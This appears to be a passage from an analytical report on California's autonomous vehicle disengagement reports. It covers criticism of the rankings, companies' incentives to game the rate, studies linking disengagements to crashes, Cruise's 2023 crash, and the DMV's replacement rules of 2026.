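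Even people who distrusted the rate kept using it. Brad Templeton called it "a messy statistic" in his 2019 article for Robohub, just after writing that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability. In 2020, The Robot Report explained why the ratio was an incomplete measure and then named Baidu the "leader". It noted the criticisms again in 2021, in an article with a table sorted from best to worst. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes the mileage, disengagement and crash reports as "surrogate assessments" of safety, although it also criticises the disengagement rule as too imprecise for uniform reporting.

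Money was also at stake. Some analysts valued Waymo at more than $100 billion in early 2020, when it had only a small taxi service in Phoenix. A company with few paying customers has to persuade investors in other ways, and a state government website is a credible place to point them. But Richard Windsor, who runs the research firm Radio Free Mobile, wrote that weaknesses in the data made it impossible to separate the leading Chinese and American companies, and a venture investor told Nikkei much the same.

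### Consumer Watchdog's case for publication

Consumer Watchdog, a Californian non-profit group, instead used the filings to argue that the technology was not ready for the roads without "supervision by a human driver", in the words of John Simpson, who ran its privacy project. The group's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* cited the 2016 reports, including Waymo's 124 disengagements and the car-parts maker Delphi's 178 in 3,125 miles.

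This claim rests on weaker assumptions than a ranking does. Ranking Waymo above Delphi requires assuming that both counted the same events on similar roads, while concluding that Waymo's cars still needed a driver requires only that some of the 124 takeovers were necessary. In Waymo's own simulations, nine of them would have ended in contact with an obstacle or another road user if the driver had not taken over. If Waymo left out other takeovers that mattered, they would strengthen Simpson's case.

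Residents could also learn from the descriptions in the filings what problems the cars had on nearby streets, even without comparing companies. Delphi's drivers, for example, had taken over because of construction zones, emergency vehicles, poor lane markings and a traffic light that the car failed to detect.

Simpson made a weaker argument in 2018, when he said that the industry average of one disengagement every 220 miles was not nearly safe enough for deployment. Two small test programmes dominated that average, so it was a poor guide to the companies closest to launching a service. He was probably still right that those companies were not ready.

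His argument also did not work in reverse. Although disengagements showed that a human was still necessary, a filing without any would not have shown that the car could do without one. *Consumer Group Says Self-Driving Cars Aren't Ready for Public Roads* (Shaw, 2019) reported that in February 2019 Consumer Watchdog was still using the latest filings to argue that the cars needed a human. The filings could support that conclusion for years without indicating how close the industry was to cars that didn't need one.

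Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* describes another critic, a writer named Marchand, who used Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017 to argue that its cars were less safe than human drivers and belonged on private tracks. The figure can't support that comparison, because nobody sits beside human drivers to take the wheel at the first doubt, so they have no disengagement rate.

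Simpson valued the reports mainly because, he said, the public had no other way to learn what companies were doing in their road tests. He also wanted the companies to publish video and technical data after crashes. His case for publication still holds despite the problems with the rankings, most of which are reasons to publish more detail.

### How a company could lower its rate

Once reporters, investors and rivals were watching the rate, companies had a reason to improve the number itself. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A measure is useful because it tends to move with something people care about. People under pressure to improve the measure look for the easiest way to do it, which often leaves the thing they care about unchanged.

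For takeovers by a test driver, the rate is roughly the product of three quantities:

reported rate = s × t × r

Here s is the number of situations per 1,000 miles in which a driver might take over, t is the share of those situations in which the driver does, and r is the share of those takeovers that the company reports. Better software and easier roads both reduce s. t depends on how cautious the driver is, and r depends on how cautious the reviewer is.

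Suppose a car meets two such situations per 1,000 miles, its driver takes over in half of them, and the company reports half of the takeovers. The reported rate is 0.5 per 1,000 miles, or one disengagement every 2,000 miles. If the company then picks slightly easier routes, tells its drivers to be a little more patient and narrows its reporting rule, so that each of the three quantities falls by 30%, it reports one disengagement about every 5,800 miles. That is nearly three times better than before, with the same software.

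The most dangerous of these changes is discouraging cautious takeovers. If the software would cope on its own in 99 out of 100 borderline moments, a driver who always waits can keep 99 disengagements out of the filing, but the hundredth moment may put a cyclist in hospital. Urmson told Claims Journal that measuring by disengagement rate created an "odd incentive" for drivers, who might feel pressure when deciding whether to step in. Google's Ron Medford had given the DMV the same warning in 2014.

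In December 2019, Templeton (2019) argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the state should end the reports and measure how safely companies tested, not how good their prototypes were. A poor prototype can be tested safely if its driver always takes over in time, and even a good one can be dangerous if the driver hesitates. On this view, a high disengagement rate can be a sign of responsible testing, and a ranking that marks companies down for it works against the public interest.

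He accepted that companies would "develop to the test" under almost any measure. He proposed making a company pay two or three times the usual cost of any crash its cars caused in the early years. That would be harder to game, since a crash is harder to redefine than a takeover, but the public would learn little before someone got hurt.

A second way to improve the rate is to choose easy roads. Vogt accused companies of doing this in the essay that Jalopnik quoted, writing that they "carefully curate demo routes", stay away from areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limit the manoeuvres the car attempts. The press tended to report two numbers, total miles and miles per disengagement, and long drives on quiet roads improve both. The law firm Fenwick (2020) pointed out that judging companies this way hinders development, because a safe test that requires many takeovers makes a company look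 less ready, even if that test would teach its engineers the most.

Smith told Hawkins that if he wanted to look good, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and save his serious testing for other places. He said a company seeking only "easy legitimacy for prospective investors" could get a California permit and never test. Fenwick worried that the reports would also discourage simulation, because a company that tests in software has fewer road miles to report.

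Reclassifying events is the easiest way to lower the reported disengagement rate. It requires no new routes or instructions to drivers, only a reviewer who decides that a takeover was routine. It puts nobody at risk directly, but it makes the filing less informative.

### Evidence that companies acted on the incentives

Direct evidence that companies manipulated their rates is thin. Medford's warning was a prediction, made before any company had filed a report. Templeton wrote in 2019 that the metric was pushing companies towards things that "may be unsafe". Vogt went further in 2020 and described companies as already curating their routes, but the passages Jalopnik quoted name no company. Fenwick likewise mentioned people in the industry who accused competitors of making their miles easier over time, without naming them. Vogt also had an interest in making the accusation, because Cruise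 tested in San Francisco and looked better if readers thought its rivals were avoiding streets like San Francisco's.

Companies' motives for the documented changes in behaviour are not on record. Apple narrowed its counting rule in July 2018, and its figure rose from 1.1 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. A narrower rule would improve a company's ranking, but Apple adopted it seven months before anyone ranked it worst, and explained the change openly in its letter to the DMV. Apple may have wanted to avoid a bad headline, or it may have decided that reporting every takeover wasted everyone's time.

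Cruise split its 2019 filing into two halves because of what it described as upgrades and revamped testing procedures, VentureBeat reported.

| Cruise in 2019 | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 328,285 | 43 | 7,635 |
| Second half | 502,755 | 25 | 20,110 |

The difference is far too large to be chance. Cruise attributed part of it to new testing procedures, which are separate from how well the car drove. The procedures could have included better training, so that drivers no longer grabbed the wheel needlessly, or instructions to hold back from taking over. Cruise deserves some credit for reporting the two periods separately, since a single annual average would have hidden the change.

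Uber is a clearer example of a company testing elsewhere. In late 2016 it ended a pilot in San Francisco rather than apply for a California testing permit, and Harris found it testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require disengagement reports. But Uber avoided all of the permit's conditions by not applying, and nothing shows that it objected most to the disengagement report.

Uber's programme is also the one that federal investigators examined most closely. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while in autonomous mode with a driver at the wheel (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). If pressure to keep disengagements down had affected Uber's drivers, the investigation would be a natural place to look for evidence of it.

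NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes serious weaknesses in Uber's self-driving programme. The division had no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety team. In autumn 2017, it stopped assigning each car a second operator, whose job had included spotting abnormal driving. The Tempe cars mostly repeated an 11.2-mile route, which the driver in the crash had covered 73 times. Monotony and working alone make it harder to stay alert.

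The same document contains no target for disengagements and no instruction to avoid them. Drivers had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and take control for any unsafe manoeuvre. Uber awarded bonuses for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the driver in the crash had received one for the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended revising drivers' performance metrics to ensure attentiveness and reward safety. This is the closest thing to evidence of a bad incentive, but it suggests only that the old metrics fell short, not that they rewarded few takeovers. Arizona collected no disengagement reports, so nothing a driver did in Tempe could have changed Uber's place in a Californian ranking.

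Several companies did not put their rank first. Aurora accepted a disengagement rate about 130 times Cruise's and explained why. Waymo expanded in San Francisco with a new vehicle in 2021, the year it fell to eighth. It could have kept testing its old minivans on familiar suburban streets if staying at the top had been its priority.

The filings could not have settled the question in any case, because a rate that falls for innocent reasons looks just like one that has been gamed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car, even if the system has not changed. This can happen without any instruction or target. To distinguish between growing trust, pressure on drivers and better software, an investigator would need each company's log of every switch out of autonomous mode, the instructions its drivers received and a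 record of how close the car came to other road users before each takeover. The DMV did not request any of these on its form.

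## Whether disengagements predict crashes

None of the main studies of the California filings shows that a company's disengagement rate predicts how often its cars crash. Several found that crashes rise with miles driven, but the same is true of almost any event on the road.

### From an unsafe action to a crash

Treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety assumes that in every disengagement, the self-driving system did something unsafe and the car would have crashed if the test driver had not taken over. If that were true, a car that needed a takeover every 10,000 miles would crash every 10,000 miles without a test driver.

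Google simulated the 69 driver takeovers in its first report, and only 13 of them, or 19%, ended in contact. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the other 56 as still safety-critical because they involved tasks such as reading traffic lights correctly or yielding to pedestrians. So even a real mistake usually does no harm. *Google releases detailed intervention rates*, a commentary on the same report, compares this with human drivers, who often look away, text or doze off for a moment without crashing. The commentary also assumes that a driverless car would switch to a simpler backup system if it detected a fault, so a failure would not necessarily leave the car out of control.

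Crashes can also happen without a takeover. Another driver may rear-end a test car at a red light before the person inside has any reason to take over. Sometimes neither the software nor the test driver notices a fault. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) warned that disengagement data probably understate sensor failures. Companies may not report a failure that another part of the system compensated for, or one that nobody detected and that caused no crash.

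We can write the crash rate that a reader wants to know as

crash rate without a test driver = (takeover rate × share of takeovers that prevented a crash) + rate of crashes with no takeover

The filings give a rough takeover rate, but not the share of takeovers that prevent a crash or the rate of crashes with no takeover. Suppose company A's drivers take over 100 times per million miles and 2% of those takeovers prevent a crash. Company B's drivers take over 25 times per million miles, and 20% of those takeovers prevent one. Leaving aside crashes with no takeover, A's cars would crash twice per million miles without a driver to intervene, and B's five times. B has worse software but a quarter as many disengagements because its drivers step in only when a crash looks close.

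### Studies that link crashes to mileage

Dixit and colleagues used the first set of filings, which covered 460,097 autonomous miles between September 2014 and November 2015. Google drove 92% of those miles and had nine of the ten crashes. Across all companies, the correlation between monthly miles and monthly crashes was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For Google alone, it was 0.49, with a p-value of 0.065. Dixit and colleagues call the Google result statistically significant, but its p-value is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

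The correlation between cumulative miles and cumulative crashes was 0.98, but running totals can only go up, so any two will almost always correlate strongly. Google's cumulative disengagements would also have correlated with its cumulative crashes, as would a running total of something unrelated to safety, such as how often its cars were washed.

The published analysis does not test whether companies or months with more disengagements per mile also had more crashes per mile. Dixit and colleagues did find that months with more automatic handovers per mile had more driver takeovers per mile, with a correlation of 0.73. They attributed this to trust, since drivers who have seen the software fail may step in sooner. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis used data from only Google and Mercedes-Benz, and Mercedes-Benz had roughly 900 times as many disengagements per mile. Pooling data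 from such different companies could produce a strong correlation even if trust had no effect.

*Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) extended the crash data to March 2017 and found a correlation of 0.986 between the two running totals. Its list of 26 individual crashes is more informative. The car was in autonomous mode at impact in 16 of them, the test driver had already taken over in six, and a human had been driving throughout in four. The software did not hand over control by itself before any of the 26 crashes, although such handovers made up 80% of the disengagements in Google's first report.

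About 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions, in which another driver usually hit the test car. Favarò and colleagues judged that the autonomous vehicle was not at fault in 22 of the 26 crashes. Many of the crashes happened without a prior takeover. But the sample is biased because it excludes crashes that test drivers presumably prevented by taking over, and the list can't be used to estimate how many.

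In 2018, Favarò and colleagues studied trends, triggers and the average distance between failures in the disengagement reports. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) cites a figure of one crash per 178 disengagements, which appears to come from that study. This ratio does not establish a link between disengagements and crashes, because it only divides one total by another and could be calculated for two unrelated kinds of event.

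### One crash per 127 disengagements

*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2018 paper by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, found a different ratio from nearly the same filings. It counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes, or one crash per 127 disengagements, across 12 companies, 144 cars and about 1.1 million miles from September 2014 to November 2016. The paper says that 42 of the disengagements "led to accidents", which treats every crash as the result of a disengagement. This is hard to reconcile with Favarò and colleagues' list, which includes 16 cars that were still driving themselves when the crash happened.

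The crash count is also odd. Banerjee and colleagues count 42 crashes by November 2016, while Favarò and colleagues count 26 by the following March. Most of the difference comes from Cruise, which has 14 crashes in the Banerjee paper and two in the Favarò paper. The most likely explanation is that Banerjee and colleagues included crash reports from later in 2017 but no mileage from those months. If so, their crash rates are too high, particularly for Cruise.

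If disengagements predicted crashes, companies should have similar numbers of disengagements per crash. Banerjee and colleagues found 18 for Waymo, 20 for Cruise, 135 for Nissan and 572 for Delphi. Nissan and Delphi had only one crash each, so their figures are very uncertain, but there is still little basis for using a single rate to convert disengagements into crashes across the industry.

The paper also used disengagements to calculate crash rates, because the DMV had blacked out the identities of some cars in the crash reports. It divided disengagements per mile by disengagements per crash to get crashes per mile. The disengagements should cancel out, leaving the same answer as dividing crashes by miles. But the paper seems to have used the median car's disengagement rate in one part of the calculation and the fleet's total in the other, so including disengagements only introduced error.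 This method gives Waymo about one crash every 24,000 miles, while the paper's own totals give one every 42,000. For Cruise, the figures are 113 miles by this method and 715 from the totals.

Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, in *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, came closest to studying the link between disengagements and crashes directly. They modelled three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without one, and a crash without a disengagement. Software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. Khattak and colleagues concluded that disengagements are part of how these vehicles stay safe, which is nearly the opposite of counting each one against the car. However, their model omits the most common outcome, a stretch of driving with neither event. It can therefore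 help explain which events end in a crash, but it cannot be used to convert a company's disengagement rate into a crash rate per mile.

Most later studies did not compare disengagements with crashes. In August 2024, a US Department of Transportation study by Khan and colleagues sorted disengagements by cause and left the comparison with crash data to a later stage. Ward used machine learning to group the 2023 disengagement descriptions and used no crash data. *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison easier by publishing cleaned disengagement records for 2014 to 2019 alongside crash records up to March 2020. But the disengagement filings do not give locations, so researchers cannot check whether disengagements and crashes happened at the same junctions.

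### Cruise and Waymo in 2017

As a rough test, Bigelow compared the companies' own disengagement filings for the year to November 2017 with their crash reports from the same period. Cruise drove 26% of the autonomous miles in the state and had 21 of the state's 27 reported crashes. Waymo had four, and Zoox and Uber had one each.

| Year to November 2017 | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 131,676 | 352,545 |
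| Disengagements | 105 | 63 |
| Crashes | 21 | 4 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,254 | 5,596 |
| Miles per crash | 6,270 | 88,136 |
| Disengagements per crash | 5 | 16 |

Waymo had a lower disengagement rate than Cruise and also a lower crash rate, but the gap in crashes was larger. Cruise's disengagement rate was 4.5 times Waymo's, while its crash rate was 14 times Waymo's. Chance does not explain the gap in crashes. If both companies had the same true crash rate, the probability of Cruise having 21 or more of their 25 combined crashes would be less than one in a million.

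Cruise attributed its crashes at least partly to San Francisco's complex traffic, which probably does cause more takeovers and more collisions, including collisions that are other drivers' fault. If so, the two measures could agree about Cruise and Waymo because of differences in traffic, and their agreement would be weak evidence about the software.

Cruise's record fits less well with the idea that fewer disengagements mean safer driving. Its disengagement rate improved thirteenfold between the first three months of the reporting year and the last three, which were its best. But in two of those last three months, September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, so some of the crashes cannot have had a reported disengagement. Cruise drove nearly half of its miles for the year in the last three months, so more crashes were to be expected, and its crash rate may not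 have risen.

### The crash of October 2023

Cruise's disengagement record looked very good by 2022. In the year to November 2022, it reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles with a test driver, or about one every 96,000 miles. For 2023 it seems to have reported none. Ward analysed that year's disengagements for 21 companies, and Cruise is not among the 20 named.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but still allowed it to test with a driver. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented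 safety information. It also said Cruise had not initially disclosed that the car moved again after stopping, but Cruise said it had shown officials the full video.

The disengagement reports could hardly have revealed this fault. The car had no test driver to take over, and companies did not report disengagements under a deployment permit. Miles with a test driver would have revealed little either, because a driver whose car has just hit someone takes control immediately. The software almost never controls what the car does next, so a company could drive millions of supervised miles without finding out that the software would respond badly.

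One crash is too little data to estimate a rate precisely. If Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, a single event of this kind would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million. The uncertainty is even greater than that range suggests, because people chose to study this type of event only after it had happened. The crash does not prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall, or that the company's disengagement filings were false.

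A single crash can prove that a fault exists. Other Cruise cars ran the same software and would probably have made the same mistake in the same position. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November. Engineers could tell that the fault needed fixing without knowing how often the situation would come up, because it could make a car drive off with a person underneath.

### Converting disengagements into crashes

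People still try to calculate a crash rate from the disengagement rate. A paper from June 2026 by Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, puts Waymo's 2023 rate at one disengagement every 60,000 miles. It then assumes that 2% to 8% of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision without the driver:

60,000 ÷ 0.08 = 750,000 miles per crash

60,000 ÷ 0.02 = 3,000,000 miles per crash

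The paper compares this with 2.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers, or one every 476,000 miles, and concludes that Waymo's rate is lower. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly every number in it has a problem.

The figure of 60,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo cannot be right. Chen and colleagues list 119 Waymo disengagements in 2023, while Khan and colleagues counted 212 in the same state data. For 2022 the two counts are 84 and 163. Chen and colleagues' mileage is also wrong, because their 2023 figures for Waymo and Cruise add up to 9.2 million miles, more than the DMV's total of 9.07 million for every company in the state. Even if Waymo had driven all 9.07 million miles, 212 disengagements would be one every 42,800 miles.

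The range of 2% to 8% has no traceable source. The paper attributes it to "industry estimates" based on simulations that Waymo disclosed, but names no estimate and cites Waymo's general safety page. In Waymo's 2016 filing, nine of 124 disengagements would have ended in contact, and that share, 7%, falls within the range. But in Google's first report the share was 19% of driver takeovers, and Bloomfield and colleagues used about one in five for the same purpose. They added that it was unclear how to treat disengagements the software had started.

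Switching to that figure reverses the paper's conclusion. The table gives the expected miles per crash. The comparable figure for human drivers is 476,000.

| Share of disengagements that would end in a crash | One disengagement every 60,000 miles | One disengagement every 42,800 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000,000 | 2,140,000 |
| 8% | 750,000 | 535,000 |
| 19% (13 of 69) | 318,000 | 227,000 |

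Chen and colleagues also apply a percentage meant for "critical" disengagements to all disengagements, without saying which were critical. For Waymo, this probably discounts the harmless events twice. If Waymo had already used simulations to leave most of the harmless takeovers out of its filing, as Khan and colleagues describe, the share of dangerous takeovers among those it reported should be well above the share among all takeovers.

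Finally, the calculation leaves out every crash that happens without a takeover, including the rear-end collisions that dominated the early crash reports. The human figure of 2.1 per million includes rear-end collisions. It counts police-recorded crashes on all kinds of roads across the country, while the Waymo figure counts hypothetical collisions of any severity on the company's test routes in California. The calculation is no evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, although they may well do so.

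### Counting crashes directly

Once cars drive without anyone at the wheel, nobody has to guess what would have happened without a test driver. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. In this kind of analysis, Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities.

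A comparable figure for human drivers is hard to work out. People don't report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even light contact, so simply comparing totals would be unfair to Waymo. A national average would also be misleading because it includes rural roads and freeways where robotaxis have done little or no driving. The analyst has to choose a type of crash that both sources record in a similar way, correct for crashes missing from police records, and compare driving on similar roads.

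In 2024, a working group from universities, insurers and industry published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which makes 15 recommendations for studies comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. They cover data quality and validity, transparency, and the interpretation of results. In practice, a good study should use the same definition of a crash for both groups, compare similar driving, state its uncertainty and disclose who paid for it. Disengagement rankings would have failed on the first two points.

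Waymo's result deserves some caution because the company wrote the analysis, supplied the mileage and chose the adjustments. Its researchers also led work on the RAVE checklist, though the co-authors included staff of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Outsiders can check part of the analysis because the federal regulator publishes the crash reports. The institute's own study found 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million miles. That percentage and Waymo's measure different things, but both studies found fewer crashes, so Waymo's choices alone are unlikely to have produced its result.

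Even a perfect comparison of injury crashes would not show how the cars compare on deaths, which are far rarer. The comparison also averages over several years of software, so it could miss a new fault in the latest version. Still, the public wants to avoid injury crashes, and Waymo can't lower their number by changing its instructions to its test drivers.

The main disadvantage of crash data is that they arrive late. Disengagement figures were available years before any company had enough driverless miles for a crash comparison, but Waymo's rate poorly predicted what followed. Waymo fell to eighth place in the 2021 rankings, behind Cruise, and went on to accumulate the industry's largest set of driverless crash data. Two companies are too few to calculate a correlation, but a measure that was misleading for both of the state's biggest testers is not reliable.

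### Finding faults and following one company

The records are more useful for finding out what goes wrong. In *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) trained a language model to extract causes from 14,282 reports filed between 2014 and 2020. Test drivers started more than 80% of the disengagements, but more than 75% were caused by system errors in perceiving the surroundings, locating the car, planning or control. This is some evidence that drivers were often reacting to a real problem, even if it would seldom have ended in a crash.

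Khan and colleagues found that errors in predicting what other road users would do were the most common cause of disengagements in 2022 and 2023 combined, at 24%, followed by planning errors at 21%. They also tested whether AI models could sort the reports by cause. Google's Gemini Pro agreed with the human reviewers on about 95% of the 2023 reports but on only 74% to 78% of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher mostly because many reports repeated the same sentence, so one correct answer could count hundreds of times.

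Repetition also skews the industry totals. Prediction errors were the leading fault in the 2023 filings, but almost all of them were Apple's. Ward traced 1,926 of the 6,584 disengagements to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan, and Khan and colleagues, using a different method, put 1,980 in their prediction category. Prediction errors made up 60% of Apple's 3,194 reports, or about 1,900. The agreement between the two studies therefore doesn't show that the fault was common across the industry.

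The same data can help an engineer or a DMV official decide what to ask a single company. Perception problems fell from 45% of Waymo's reports in 2022 (about 73) to 25% in 2023 (about 53), even though its total rose. Control problems rose from about 88 to 108. An official could reasonably ask whether a change to the sensors or the perception software had worked, and what was going wrong with the control of the car. If Waymo had kept its definition of a disengagement, its routes and its test instructions the same, the change per mile would be decent evidence of progress on perception problems. Without that information, the change is only a reason to ask Waymo for an explanation.

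Companies can learn much more from disengagements because they have the logs. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a disengagement blamed on poor route planning might have started with a sensor that gave the planner wrong data. Someone reading the DMV's files can't tell the two apart, but a company can trace the error back through the car's recordings. It can then use the result as evidence of the sensor's reliability, alongside simulations and tests of the sensor in isolation.

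## What permits depended on and what replaced the reports

California never set a disengagement rate that a company had to reach to get or keep a permit. Mercedes-Benz reported a disengagement every 1.3 miles in its first filing and again for 2017, so it evidently kept its testing permit after the first result. Reporting no disengagements did not entitle a company to the next permit either.

The law required companies to file the reports, but poor disengagement figures had no automatic consequence. CollisionWeek reported that the DMV suspended one company's permit for failing to file.

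Reporters and investors used the disengagement rate to judge which company was closest to running cars without a driver. The DMV only had to decide whether each company's cars were safe enough in the places and conditions it had applied for. Ranking the companies was little help, because the department decides each application separately and the rules don't limit the number of permits. The DMV could question a company about a bad report, but a good report did little to protect a company's permits. In 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits even though Cruise had one of the best disengagement records in the state.

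### Applications under the 2026 rules

The California DMV's 2026 testing rules require a company to drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it applies to test without one. The miles have to come from throughout the operational design domain in the application. The company also submits:

- the mileage of each car
- the number and causes of system failures in the past year
- its crash reports and hard-braking events for the same year
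- a description of its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe
- a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars
- an explanation of how a car brings itself to a stop when something goes wrong.

None of the counts has a maximum. The DMV may refuse a permit if it finds that the cars pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". Its deployment rules use the same standard. The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the system poses no such risk, and the rules let the DMV decide how much evidence is enough.

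The 50,000 miles are a minimum amount of experience and show little about how often a fleet will crash. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison with Waymo, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet that crashed at that rate would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash, and one that crashed three times as often would still have a 54% chance. The requirement does make a company drive in the ordinary conditions of its area before it removes the driver, but the rules do not specify how many of the miles must be on harder streets or at night.

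At each stage, companies testing heavy trucks may drive up to 400,000 of their 500,000 miles in other states, as long as they submit the same reports for those miles.

### How disengagements left the rules

The California Legislature proposed a different set of reports before the DMV did. In 2024, it passed Assembly Bill 3061, which would have required reports both from companies testing their cars and from those that had already deployed them. From July 2025, companies would also have sent the DMV quarterly summaries of miles driven, immobilizations (cars stuck on the road) and certain traffic violations. Under an amended version of the bill, they would have had to provide the permit number and vehicle identification number associated with the mileage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the DMV now collects information on mileage, immobilizations and traffic violations under rules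 it adopted two years later.

The DMV's April 2025 draft would have given disengagements a larger role by making the reports monthly and the counts a formal part of an application for driverless testing. The draft also included the concept of a system failure, but only for cars already in deployment.

Written comments closed on 9 June 2025. The next day, the California DMV held a public hearing in San Francisco, attended by manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies. The department described the industry as "collectively opposed" to more disengagement reporting. Companies argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures are all similar events, in which the system stops driving. They said disengagements have the weakest connection with safety because drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons.

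The DMV agreed. In December 2025, it moved the definition of a system failure into the testing rules and deleted disengagements from both the regular reports and the applications, a deletion much like the one Google had requested in 2014. Two more comment periods followed, from 3 to 18 December and from 21 January to 5 February 2026. On 20 February, the DMV announced the mileage from the last full year of disengagement reports and listed the reports' proposed replacements in the same press release. It adopted the final rules on 28 April.

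The California DMV wrote in its final statement of reasons that it had removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That is a fair criticism of the rankings, but the department supported it by describing the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", which is broader than the rule's text in the California Code of Regulations.

The old definition covered failures and takeovers that safety required, and the new rule keeps only the failures. The DMV describes the change as removing clutter while keeping the events that matter, but the old wording never required companies to report precautionary takeovers. Many companies reported them anyway, which the department could have addressed by specifying when safety requires a takeover.

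### San Francisco's case for keeping the rate

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wanted a stricter permit system that used disengagement rates as one of several measures. The final rules went against each of its main requests.

| What SFCTA wanted | What the 2026 rules contain |
|---|---|
| Disengagement rates, alongside other measures | No disengagement reports |
| Miles broken down by place, type of road and time | Miles for each vehicle, by month and type of testing permit |
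| Public thresholds for moving to the next stage | Minimum mileage and a test of "unreasonable risk" |
| At least a million miles before moving to the next stage | 50,000 miles at each stage for most light vehicles |

The DMV answers with the general objection in its statement of reasons, that disengagements include too many voluntary and routine events. SFCTA's position allows for this, because a flawed measure can still be useful alongside better ones. For example, if a company reported hardly any system failures but its drivers took over every few miles, the DMV would have good reason to ask why, but under the new rules it may never see the takeovers.

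Public thresholds are harder to defend when they apply to disengagements. If a permit had depended on the disengagement rate, companies would have had a much stronger reason than headlines gave them to discourage cautious takeovers or leave them out of the report. Collecting the rate without setting a threshold for it would have been safer.

A crash-free record becomes useful evidence of safety at roughly a million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that drives that far without a crash has, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than 3.0 crashes per million miles, which is below the human figure of 4.06. After 50,000 crash-free miles, the limit is 60 per million. But a fleet with Waymo's rate of 1.28 would have only a 28% chance of driving a million miles without a crash, so a million miles would work better as a minimum sample than as a test that allows no crashes.

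The longer distance would also have favoured large companies, and might have kept out small ones however good their cars were. Waymo drives a million miles in about two days, while AutoX would have needed almost 25 years at its 2020 pace in California.

SFCTA's request for more detailed mileage is the best justified, because without that data nobody can correct for differences in where companies drive. The DMV dropped a similar proposal, which would have had trucking companies list every route they use, after commenters objected that the lists would be a burden to maintain. But software could use the cars' logs to add up the miles by road and hour, so nobody would have to maintain a list.

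### The new reports

The 2026 rules replace one yearly report with several, and which ones a company files depends on its permit.

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving-task system failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, for level 3 cars |
| Vehicle immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, for level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
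| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | On the federal timetable | On the federal timetable | On the federal timetable |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours of receipt | Within 72 hours of receipt | Within 72 hours of receipt |

Companies submit the monthly and quarterly data on standard electronic templates, which should make the files much easier to compare than the old free-text descriptions.

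The DMV stops routinely collecting reports of hard braking and system failures from a level 4 robotaxi once it carries paying passengers, although both could warn of trouble before anyone gets hurt. For privately owned cars, companies also leave out the time, place and vehicle identification number of each immobilization or system failure.

### Takeovers when nothing has malfunctioned

The closest successor to a disengagement is what the rules call a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", or driving-task system failure for short. The California DMV defines it as a malfunction in the self-driving system or another part of the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. This includes cases where the system's performance "is degraded or inhibited". A company has to report each time a test driver takes over "in response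 to" such a failure.

In a variation on the earlier example of the double-parked van and the cyclist, every sensor and computer is working and the software has detected the cyclist. It wrongly judges the gap to be big enough and starts to pull out, so the driver grabs the wheel. The old rule plainly counted this as a disengagement, because safety required the driver to take over. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether the software's bad judgement is a malfunction.

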